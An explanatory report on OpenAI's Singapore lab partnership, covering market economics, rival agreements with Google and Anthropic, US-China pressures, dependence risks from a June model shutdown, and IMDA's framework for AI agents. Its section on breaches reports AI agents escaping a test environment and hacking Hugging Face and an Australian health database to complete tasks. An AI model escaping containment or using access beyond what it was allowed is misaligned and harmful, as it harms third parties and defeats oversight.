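The Next Web argued in May that Singapore is too small a market to justify a 200-person lab commercially. It concluded that the lab must also serve customers in Indonesia, Vietnam, the Philippines, Malaysia, Thailand and perhaps Hong Kong, but it gave no figures and named no regional customers to support the argument.

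Singapore could probably supply enough work. If 150 of the 200 staff are FDEs working in teams of three on six-month projects, they would finish 100 projects a year. Twenty-five large organisations with four projects each a year would keep them busy, and Singapore has enough banks, hospitals, ministries and regional headquarters for that.

Finding enough revenue is harder. At the S$400,000 a year per role assumed earlier, 200 people would cost S$80 million a year. The invented insurer paid S$182,500 a year for model use, so OpenAI would need about 440 such systems to cover staff costs, before paying for any computing. At 100 projects a year, building them would take more than four years. Working across a larger region wouldn't let the same engineers complete more projects, but OpenAI could choose larger customers. The Next Web's conclusion is therefore plausible, although a few very large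 contracts in Singapore could change this result, and OpenAI might accept a loss for good relations with the government.

The best evidence that OpenAI chose Singapore as a regional base is its advertisement for forward deployed engineers, in which it tells applicants to expect to travel half the time. OpenAI's startup team in Singapore already covers all of Asia-Pacific, and its training programme with Grab will reach six countries. The team and the programme also show that OpenAI uses Singapore as a hub, but only the advertisement is about the engineers the lab will employ.

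The May announcements are less clear. OpenAI promised to make Singapore "one of its global hubs" for FDEs, which could mean that FDEs based there will serve other countries or only that many will be based there. MDDI wrote that the staff would help "Singaporean partners" and did not mention customers abroad, but a government has reason to stress the local benefit. If FDEs do spend half their time in other countries, 150 of them would give Singapore's organisations the equivalent of about 75 full-time engineers.

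Hong Kong is the least likely place on The Next Web's list. Some leading American AI tools are not available there, according to The Business Times' *Singapore courts AI firms in edge over its rival Hong Kong* (2026), and engineers can't deploy models that their customers aren't allowed to use.

### What Singapore wanted from the deal

Chng, the permanent secretary who signed for Singapore, described the government's policy as "anchoring global frontier companies here". An anchor company is one that attracts others. Engineers move to a city with several possible employers, and startups like to be near large customers and experienced staff. Singapore also wants the jobs themselves, especially now that EDB expects each year's new investments to create fewer of them.

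The government works hard to attract these companies. The Business Times reports that officials build relationships with the biggest overseas AI companies and help newcomers find their way around the country. During the Formula One race in October, they hosted dinners and panel discussions for a group of AI startup founders, several of whom left with plans for a Singapore office.

More than 40 AI companies opened or announced an office in Singapore in 2026, according to Bloomberg. Almost half are American, and most of those chose Singapore for their first office in Asia. OpenAI has promised 200 jobs in Singapore and hasn't said how many will go to local staff. The French company Mistral AI is also seeking 200 people, but for all of Asia-Pacific, and wants an even split between local and international staff.

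The arrivals fit the anchor theory but don't prove it. OpenAI had been in Singapore since 2024, and the newcomers had reasons to come that didn't depend on OpenAI, including the same government help. Nathan Xu, who heads the American notetaking company Plaud, told Ang that hiring good engineers was his biggest problem and praised Singapore's universities. More AI companies also mean more competition for the engineers OpenAI wants to hire.

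### Agreements with Google and Anthropic

On the day of the OpenAI signing, MDDI also announced a new agreement with Google, which builds on one from 2022. Under the agreement, described in MDDI's *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact* (2026), the National Research Foundation will work with Google DeepMind to train scientists to use AI research tools. A*STAR, a state research agency, plans to give its staff AI on Google's cloud. DeepMind is also exploring work with public healthcare groups on AI agents that would support patients under a doctor's authority.

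Google has already given teachers from primary level to junior college AI tools for tasks such as planning lessons, and it will expand training with the Ministry of Education. Google and three government agencies have also tested AI agents that control a web browser, on tasks including software testing and applying for social assistance, and published the results. Google Cloud is expanding its own team of FDEs in Singapore, who will compete directly with OpenAI's.

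Google did not name a sum, but readers could mistake two figures from Google DeepMind for one. S$3.3 billion is an estimate of the economic value that AI could add by 2040 by speeding up research. US$7 million is the amount that Google's charitable arm is giving to a wider health coalition.

Anthropic followed in October, when it opened an office and signed an MOU with MDDI on AI safety and model testing, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*. It had started recruiting in June for two product support specialists, a research economist and the head of accounting. The economist's advertised salary was S$307,200 to S$331,200 a year. By September, Anthropic's expansion was also adding to demand for prime office space in Singapore.

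| Agreement with Singapore | Money promised | Jobs promised | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2026 | More than S$300 million | More than 200 technical roles | Help organisations use AI, and train people |
| Google, May 2026 | No sum | No number | Health and science research, schools, safe use of AI agents |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | No sum | No number | Test models, share safety knowledge, study how people adopt AI |

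OpenAI was therefore the only one of the three to attach a sum and a number of jobs to its agreement. Google may still spend as much or more in Singapore. It already had a research lab and a large business there, and may not have wanted to give a figure for them.

The Next Web interprets the two May agreements as a deliberate attempt to avoid depending on either company. MDDI did not give this as a reason, but it fits the government's behaviour. Anthropic says its coding tool is used by more than 1,500 engineers at GovTech, the government's technology agency. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, led a US$30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026, so the state has a large financial interest in one of OpenAI's main rivals. How much using more than one supplier protects Singapore depends on whether its agencies could switch between them.

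### How OpenAI's other agreements compare

Chile's agreement specifies no investment. It aims to train civil servants and support startups, neither of which requires a large team of engineers in the country. OpenAI's safety research agreement with Poland's NASK is more like Anthropic's agreement with Singapore than like OpenAI's agreement with Singapore.

The Dublin expansion is the closest match to the Singapore lab in staff and purpose, but only some of the 200 Dublin jobs are technical, while all the roles promised to Singapore are. OpenAI also presented the Dublin lab as part of its own growth, but made the Singapore lab the centre of an agreement with a government.

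Singapore is unusual because it got a sum of money, a number of jobs and a lab in one agreement. OpenAI had reasons to offer more there than in Chile. It already had paying customers and an office in Singapore, and the government wanted to use AI in its own services. The Next Web attributed the choice of Singapore partly to how ready its public bodies were to buy.

### Whether Singapore is neutral ground between the United States and China

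People who call Singapore neutral ground usually mean that American and Chinese companies can both hire, sell and open offices there. Prime Minister Wong presented this openness as policy in November, at the end of a visit to China. *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both* (Yew, 2026) reports that he wants the country to use the best technology from anywhere. He gave driverless cars as an example. The Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide already run commercial trials in Singapore, and the American company Waymo plans to start a service there in 2028.

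The government also tries to make it easier for companies to work under both Chinese and American rules. IMDA has compared its AI guidelines with those of a Chinese state research academy and matched its testing framework against an American standard. Companies operating in both markets may then avoid some duplicate paperwork.

Chinese companies have responded. In June Ang found that businesses such as Tencent, Alibaba and Manus AI, a startup that makes AI agents, treated Singapore as a first step towards selling abroad. Chinese technology companies were offering people with doctorates in AI US$150,000 to US$273,000 a year. Gunja Gargeshwari, an executive at the Israeli data company Bright Data, told her that all the AI companies he worked with from China, Korea and Japan used Singapore as a hub. Alibaba and ByteDance also train models in data centres in Singapore and Malaysia, according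 to a Financial Times report that TechSpot cites. But Ang mostly interviewed executives who had already chosen Singapore, so her interviews can't show how many companies considered it and went elsewhere.

The Next Web went further, claiming that Western AI companies can expand in Singapore without the political exposure of a launch in Tokyo or Seoul. This is hard to believe, because OpenAI opened in Tokyo before Singapore. Anthropic's Singapore office also came after those in Tokyo, Bengaluru, Seoul and Sydney, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic to set up fifth APAC office in Singapore* (2026). The same Next Web article also calls Singapore a "Western-aligned hub", which is hard to reconcile with neutrality.

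OpenAI does gain something from Singapore's openness to China. The company blocks access to its models from mainland China, but it has confirmed that it sells AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The American defence department lists all three parent companies as linked to China's military. The sales are legal, and OpenAI said, "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*. Anthropic refuses to sell its most advanced models to Chinese-owned companies anywhere.

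Selling to those customers is risky for OpenAI. In June it cut off users linked to Alibaba because it suspected them of distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a rival. OpenAI reported them to the American government. If the government bans these sales altogether, OpenAI will lose some of its customers in Singapore, though there is no sign that the lab's engineers work for them.

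Ang also found that both powers had begun to challenge Singapore's position. Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025 and sold itself to Meta for US$2 billion that December. In April 2026 the Chinese government ordered the companies to undo the sale. It claimed authority over Manus, legally a Singapore company, because Manus still had operations in China. In June the American government barred people outside the United States from using Anthropic's Mythos model, and Singapore got no exemption for being neutral.

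American pressure increased in November, when new rules required exporters to get a licence before shipping advanced AI chips to Singapore and four other countries. The US government considers the risk that chips will reach China from Singapore "higher-than-normal", and investigators are examining whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, diverted billions of dollars' worth of chips. *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, nevertheless praised Singapore's cooperation and said that trustworthy buyers would keep their access. Wong has offered to help American officials check how companies in Singapore use their chips.

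The licences could delay a bank or ministry that wants to run a model inside Singapore, but they won't stop the lab's work, because its engineers can use models that run in data centres abroad. They also show the limits of Singapore's neutrality. Singapore can decide who opens an office there, but the American government decides which chips and models may leave the United States, and Beijing claims authority over companies that began in China. Wong accepts that American and Chinese technologies may have to split in sensitive, advanced areas, and the models that OpenAI's engineers deploy are an obvious candidate.

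## Reliance on OpenAI and oversight of its systems

An organisation depends on a supplier, rather than just using its product, if losing the supplier would stop important work before the organisation could arrange a replacement. The times in this table are illustrative.

| Use of an OpenAI model | How long the organisation can wait | Time needed to switch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An office worker drafts emails with ChatGPT | Weeks | Minutes | Ordinary use |
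| A software team writes code with Codex | Weeks, if it accepts slower work | A few days | Ordinary use |
| A hospital's agent books appointments, with no backup | One day | Six weeks | Dependence |
| The same agent, with a tested backup model | One day | One hour | Ordinary use |

A hospital that uses an OpenAI model depends on the company only if it has no backup. Singapore's high use of ChatGPT per person is therefore weak evidence of dependence. A single little-known agent with no backup could be a much more serious case.

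### The argument that the partnership adds to Singapore's exposure

The argument against the partnership on these grounds has four premises:

1. Organisations in Singapore will build important work around OpenAI's models.
2. OpenAI or the American government can change those models or end access to them.
3. The organisations can't switch to another supplier quickly.
4. Without the partnership, Singapore would have fewer systems that are exposed in this way.

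The lab exists to build OpenAI's models into customers' daily work, which supports the first premise. But OpenAI hasn't named those customers, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them use the models for work they couldn't pause.

The government doesn't buy all its AI from one company. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) says that GovTech gave its staff two coding assistants, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot, in October 2025 and added Anthropic's Claude Code in April 2026. However, a public service that runs on one model may be much harder to move to another than a coding assistant is to replace, which a programmer can do in an afternoon.

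The weakest premise is that Singapore would be less exposed without the partnership. Singapore Airlines, Grab and the civil service were all using OpenAI's models before May 2026. If a bank would otherwise have hired Google's engineers, the lab only moves its dependence from one American company to another, and the American government has as much power over the bank either way. The partnership does add exposure when the lab helps an organisation automate work that people would otherwise still do. That is the lab's job, so it will probably happen in at least some cases.

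### The access restriction of June 2026

The best evidence that access can end suddenly comes from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's rivals. On 12 June, about three weeks after the signing, Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers. The American government had ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, and Anthropic said it had to disable the models for everyone to comply. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the order even covered the company's own foreign employees.

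The government cited national security as its reason. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's client guide, calls the order an escalation in the American use of export controls. In late June the government let a group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown, it lifted the controls on both models, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

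Fortune (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. It was unclear what Anthropic had changed, and Axios described the government's approach to regulating such models as ad hoc. Foreign customers could therefore learn little about how to avoid the next interruption.

In the same month, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, and OpenAI first released it to a small group of approved customers. This restriction was milder than the one on Anthropic because it delayed access to a new model, while Anthropic's customers lost models they were already using. OpenAI can also choose to end access itself, as it did in June when it cut off users linked to Alibaba.

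The premise that access can end is therefore true, although the restriction covered only two models and lasted less than three weeks. A future order could be worse for Singapore. Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. A supplier with such controls could obey a similar order by blocking only foreigners. American customers would keep their access and have less reason to press for a quick end to the restriction.

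Roy Ka-Wei Lee (2026), who teaches at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, considered what the episode meant for Singapore in *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?*, written while the models were still unavailable. He asked readers to imagine a traveller checking a suspicious bank transaction with an AI assistant that stops working because the bank has lost its model. Lee argued that "access is not the same as control" and that Singapore could use AI widely and still be vulnerable.

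Lee recommends that organisations control the parts around an AI model, such as the workflow, the tests and the human review, so that they can replace the model. He also wants the government to find out which critical services depend on which AI systems, and wants high-impact systems to have a plan for losing access. He doesn't want Singapore to turn away foreign AI companies or build a rival to every frontier model.

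### A hospital that loses its scheduling agent

How long switching takes depends on the system. Suppose, for example, that a hospital hires the lab to build an agent that handles 600 appointment requests a day. The agent reads each doctor's referral, books a suitable time and sends instructions to the patient. Ten clerks used to do this work, each handling 60 requests a day, but the hospital has since moved five of them to other jobs.

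If the model became unavailable one Friday evening, the five remaining clerks could handle 300 requests on Monday, and the other 300 would wait. An interruption as long as the one in June would last 12 working days, so the backlog would reach 3,600. Some of the waiting patients would need urgent appointments, and the clerks would have to read the referrals to identify them. The agent might clear the backlog quickly once the model returned, but by then some patients would have waited more than two weeks for an appointment date.

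The hospital could try another company's model. Engineers might connect it in a day, since the agent's links to the calendar and patient records already exist. They would then have to repeat the tests on old cases. Suppose the new model gets 440 of 500 requests right, while the old one got 480. In 35 of the 60 failures, the new model misreads the hospital's abbreviations and chooses the wrong clinic. In the other 25, it fails to tell patients not to eat before a test.

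Correcting these faults, retesting the agent and trialling it with a few clerks could take weeks. IMDA suggests that a change of model may call for a full governance review, which would add time. The premise that switching is slow is therefore plausible for an agent that does important work, mainly because of the testing. Switching the model behind a simple chatbot that answers questions about visiting hours could take a day or two.

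Preparation would prevent a growing backlog. Suppose 360 of the daily requests are routine follow-up visits that a simple program with fixed rules can book. The clerks, who have time for 300 requests, would handle the other 240, though patients might wait longer for a reply. Lee recommends a similar design, with a smaller model for routine questions, a frontier model for complex ones and people for sensitive decisions.

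The backup would add work, because the hospital would need to maintain and test two systems and keep its clerks in practice. IMDA warns that staff may forget how to do critical work by hand, which becomes a problem when agents malfunction or "become unavailable".

If OpenAI's engineers wrote the agent's instructions and the 500 test cases, the hospital should use the contract to make sure that it owns copies of both. Otherwise it would have to write new tests during the interruption, when it would have the least time to do so.

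### How Singapore could limit its dependence

Neither MDDI nor OpenAI announced that the partnership was exclusive, and the government is clearly free to work with OpenAI's rivals, since it has separate agreements with Google and Anthropic. The text of the MOU isn't public, so outsiders can't rule out a narrower restriction on particular projects.

Having several suppliers protects an organisation when one raises its prices, has a technical failure or receives an order that applies only to its models. In June, a bank that normally used Fable 5 could have switched to an OpenAI model if it had already tested that model and prepared its systems for it. Having several suppliers would not help if the American government restricted all frontier models at once, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all American.

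Open-weight models offer protection against a wider restriction. Anyone can download them and run them on their own computers, so a supplier can't switch off a copy that a hospital already has. Lee cites SEA-LION, Singapore's family of open models for Southeast Asian languages, as an example. He accepts that regional models may not match the best frontier models, but thinks they could keep routine services running during an interruption. The hospital would still need enough computing power to run the model and should test it before an emergency.

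Transferable skills also reduce dependence, because an engineer who learns to test an agent at the lab's bootcamp could use that knowledge to replace OpenAI's model. Lee wants the government to judge each big AI partnership partly by "the capability it leaves behind", including local talent, open tools and regional data. He doesn't discuss the OpenAI lab, but by his standard the promised training counts in the partnership's favour. The promises announced in May didn't include open-source tools or shared regional data.

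The government is also paying for local alternatives. In June it agreed to fund an AI expansion at the telecoms company Singtel (Young, 2026, *Singtel gets funding boost from government to strengthen AI push*). Singtel will work with Digital Industry Singapore, the government office whose head welcomed OpenAI's investment. The article links the move to Singapore's "sovereign capabilities", meaning its ability to provide AI under its own control. The funding shows the government doesn't intend to rely only on foreign companies, but it isn't evidence that Singtel can already replace OpenAI's models.

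Local ownership may also leave some dependence in place. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford University brief by Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), examined products sold to governments that want more control over AI. It found that offerings from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI can give a country more control over its computers, its data and where a model runs, but "often reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence" on the companies that sell them.

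Microsoft lets some customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud, so Microsoft can't read their data. This protects a hospital's records from a foreign government, but it doesn't keep the hospital's agent running if Microsoft has to suspend the service. Microsoft and AWS have promised to fight any order to suspend their services in Europe. The researchers treat such promises as an admission that American law still applies to those services.

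Nvidia often works with national telecoms companies, which put its chips in their own data centres. The country's data can then stay within its borders, but the telecoms company still needs an American supplier for its next chips. Kazakhstan had to wait for its first supercomputer because of American export controls on Nvidia's products, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. If Singtel used Nvidia's chips, a new restriction would still let it run the ones it had already installed, but it might struggle to expand.

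The researchers conclude that full self-sufficiency in AI is practically impossible. They advise governments to increase their choices while keeping access to the best models, for instance by using open-source AI. That advice supports a partnership with OpenAI if its customers also keep alternatives. The argument about exposure is convincing for important systems that have no backup, but much weaker as an objection to the whole partnership.

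### MDDI's two roles

MDDI is OpenAI's partner, but it also leads the government's work on AI safeguards. IMDA, an agency within MDDI, wrote the country's framework for AI agents. Teo announced the framework at the World Economic Forum in January, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Her ministry also answers MPs' questions about the dangers of AI.

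These roles can conflict. A ministry that has publicly welcomed 200 jobs from a company may hesitate to criticise that company or impose costly rules on it. But regular contact could help MDDI learn about problems early, and OpenAI has commercial reasons to cooperate.

The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) shares oversight with other authorities, which reduces the risk that its partnership with OpenAI will lead to lenient oversight. For example, the Monetary Authority of Singapore regulates banks, and the health ministry is responsible for hospitals. There is no public evidence that MDDI has treated OpenAI more leniently because of the partnership.

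### What the framework for AI agents recommends

IMDA published the framework on 22 January 2026, expanded it on 20 May, the day MDDI and OpenAI signed their agreement, and updated it again on 5 June. The May version draws on feedback from more than 60 companies and is meant for organisations that use agents they have built or bought. Its recommendations cover four areas, and the last column of the table applies them to the invented hospital.

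| Area | What IMDA recommends | What the hospital could do |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting risks in advance | Choose suitable tasks and give the agent only the access it needs | Let the agent see the calendar but not test results |
| Human accountability | Decide who is responsible, and require approval for serious or irreversible actions | Have a clerk approve any change to the date of an operation |
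| Technical controls | Test the agent, introduce it gradually and monitor what it does | Use it in one clinic for a month before adding others |
| Responsible use | Explain to users what the agent can do, and train staff who work with it | Tell patients that they are dealing with an agent and whom to call about mistakes |

IMDA prefers fixed limits to written instructions. A hospital's agent might open test results despite an instruction not to, if it misinterprets the instruction or someone tricks it. If the hospital's software blocks access to those files, the agent can't open them even then.

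The framework gives an example of matching an agent's freedom to the risk. Dayos, a Singapore software company, lets an agent handle about 60 per cent of its internal IT requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 per cent, the agent finds the cause and proposes a solution, but an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include changes to security, because mistakes there could be serious and hard to reverse.

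Google's tests with government agencies also show why IMDA wants organisations to examine each step of an agent's work as well as the final result. The agent that applied for social assistance added unnecessary personal details in a significant number of cases. When the testers read its reasoning, they found that it sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed that it had to use everything it had received. Engineers would need to correct these two faults differently.

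Under the framework, a hospital or bank that uses an agent remains accountable for what the agent does. OpenAI could have several roles in the same project, because it makes the model and its FDEs may also build the system around it. IMDA tells organisations to settle each side's duties in their contracts, including security, data protection and performance guarantees. They should also ask outside suppliers for information about how an agent works and records of what it has done. If a supplier can't provide enough, the organisation should consider using the agent for less sensitive work.

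A large bank can probably negotiate such terms with OpenAI, but a small clinic may have to accept the company's standard contract. The clinic would then be accountable for a system that it could neither fully inspect nor change.

The framework isn't legally binding, so a hospital that ignored it would not break the law for that reason alone. MDDI describes it as guidance, and IMDA mostly lists what organisations "should consider". Two law firms interpret it the same way. Baker McKenzie (2026) writes that it provides guidance for all organisations that deploy agents in Singapore, and CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* calls it a "best-practice guide".

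The hospital would still have to obey general laws, such as those on personal data, and any rules for its sector. It could also make parts of the framework binding on OpenAI by writing them into a contract. Government agencies could do the same when they buy AI. Such contracts would give the lab's customers protection that the framework alone can't guarantee.

### The breaches by OpenAI's agents

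In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. The agents did so to complete a task, and OpenAI had not intended the attack. Chee (2026) writes in *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack* that Anthropic, Meta and Google soon reported that their own AI systems had also broken into other organisations.

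On 23 September, Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, revealed a more serious case, in which an OpenAI agent had breached a national health database in June. It was the first known case of AI hacking a government network, according to Elysia Tan's *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (2026). AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't discover the breach until August and waited weeks more before telling the Australian authorities. The company apologised in October and promised to respond faster to future incidents.

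The breaches are relevant to the Applied AI Lab's customers because they buy from OpenAI and would need it to tell them quickly about a dangerous fault. In the Australian case, OpenAI was slow both to notice the problem and to report it. No known source links the breaches to the lab or its staff. Ng Cher Pong, IMDA's chief executive, described the agent in the Australian case as experimental, while the lab mainly helps customers use existing models.

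### How Singapore responded

Singapore's first answer to concerns about these incidents gave little information. In August, after reports that OpenAI's models had carried out cyberattacks on their own, an MP, Lee Hui Ying, asked how the government was assessing the risk. MDDI (2026) replied that Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state at the ministry, had already addressed the matter in Parliament on 5 May. He spoke before the agreement with OpenAI and before the company's July disclosure, so his answer can't have covered the incidents she asked about.

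On 6 October, after the Australian case, Teo told Parliament in writing that no agency had received a report of an attack on its systems by an unsupervised AI agent. She also said the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI.

The absence of a report is only partly reassuring, because Teo's answer doesn't rule out an attack that nobody has noticed. Australia's government also had no report from OpenAI in July, a month after the breach, though Singapore's agencies may have better ways to detect an intruder.

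Tan Kiat How added the next day that existing rules and guidelines apply to agents. The government was reviewing how to strengthen them, and agencies were running trials to learn how to use agents responsibly. Regulators also work with operators of critical services, such as power and water, to decide which safeguards they need, "whether voluntary or not", so some safeguards may be compulsory, at least for those operators.

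Alex Yam, another MP, asked whether AI developers must promptly notify the authorities about incidents. According to AsiaOne, Tan Kiat How replied that Singapore "certainly welcomes" companies that take responsibility and correct problems quickly. He didn't identify a legal duty to report, but said the government would keep reviewing its incident reporting rules. He also argued that Singapore can't wait for others to reveal an attack, because criminals can use public AI models too and won't announce what they have done.

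That is a good reason for agencies to improve their own defences, but developers still need to report incidents, because an AI company may be the only one that knows its agent has left a test environment. K. Shanmugam, the minister for home affairs and coordinating minister for national security, said on 13 October that governments needed to know about an incident "in real time" and to know exactly what had happened.

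Shanmugam met representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon during a cybersecurity conference in Singapore. He and officials from other countries asked AI companies to report incidents fully and immediately. When a reporter asked whether the companies had agreed, he said they had shown "an attitude of cooperation" but called the matter "a work in progress". He acknowledged that every government depends on the big technology companies, which "have the technology" and the resources.

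A government that needs a company's products has less power to punish it for reporting late. Singapore could still seek a legal duty to report or write a deadline into its contracts, and either would be stronger than a request. The partnership might make OpenAI more willing to accept such terms, but neither side has announced any.

Four days before Shanmugam spoke, Bloomberg reported that Sanghyun Lee, OpenAI's most senior public policy executive for Asia-Pacific, was leaving after six months. Lee, who is based in Singapore, had joined from Google in April and managed OpenAI's relations with governments from Australia to India. The reasons for his departure were unclear, and OpenAI declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s Singapore-based APAC policy head leaving job after 6 months, source says* (2026). The article doesn't mention the lab.

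### New measures from October and November

On 14 October IMDA announced three measures, including a guide to testing agents and a taskforce on attacks that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). The published guide covers how organisations can identify the risks, design tests, study the results and logs, and monitor the agent after launch. The taskforce of more than 20 leaders and experts will recommend ways for telecoms and media companies to defend themselves, and expects to report in the first half of 2027.

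The third measure, a scheme to accredit companies that test AI, could be especially useful to the lab's customers. The AI Verify Foundation approved the first five, including PwC Singapore, for one year. A hospital could hire one of them to check an agent OpenAI had built, rather than rely only on OpenAI's own tests. But accreditation covers particular skills, so the hospital would need to choose a company that knew how to test agents.

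Parliament returned to the subject on 4 November, when Tin Pei Ling, an MP, proposed a national registry where people could check an agent's identity and what its owner has authorised it to do. Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state at MDDI, supported the aim but did not commit the government to a registry. AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026) reports that the government will first work with industry and decide later whether it needs one.

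Some narrower systems are already under development. MAS is working with banks and AI companies on a way to verify an AI agent's identity and authority before it completes a transaction. GovTech is building an internal registry of the agents that government agencies use and the officers responsible for them.

GovTech's registry could also help with the problem that Lee described in June. If it recorded which model each agent uses and whether the agency has a tested backup, officials could quickly see which public services would stop if a supplier withdrew a model. Lau described the registry as a way to track agents and the people responsible for them, but did not say whether it would record models or backups.
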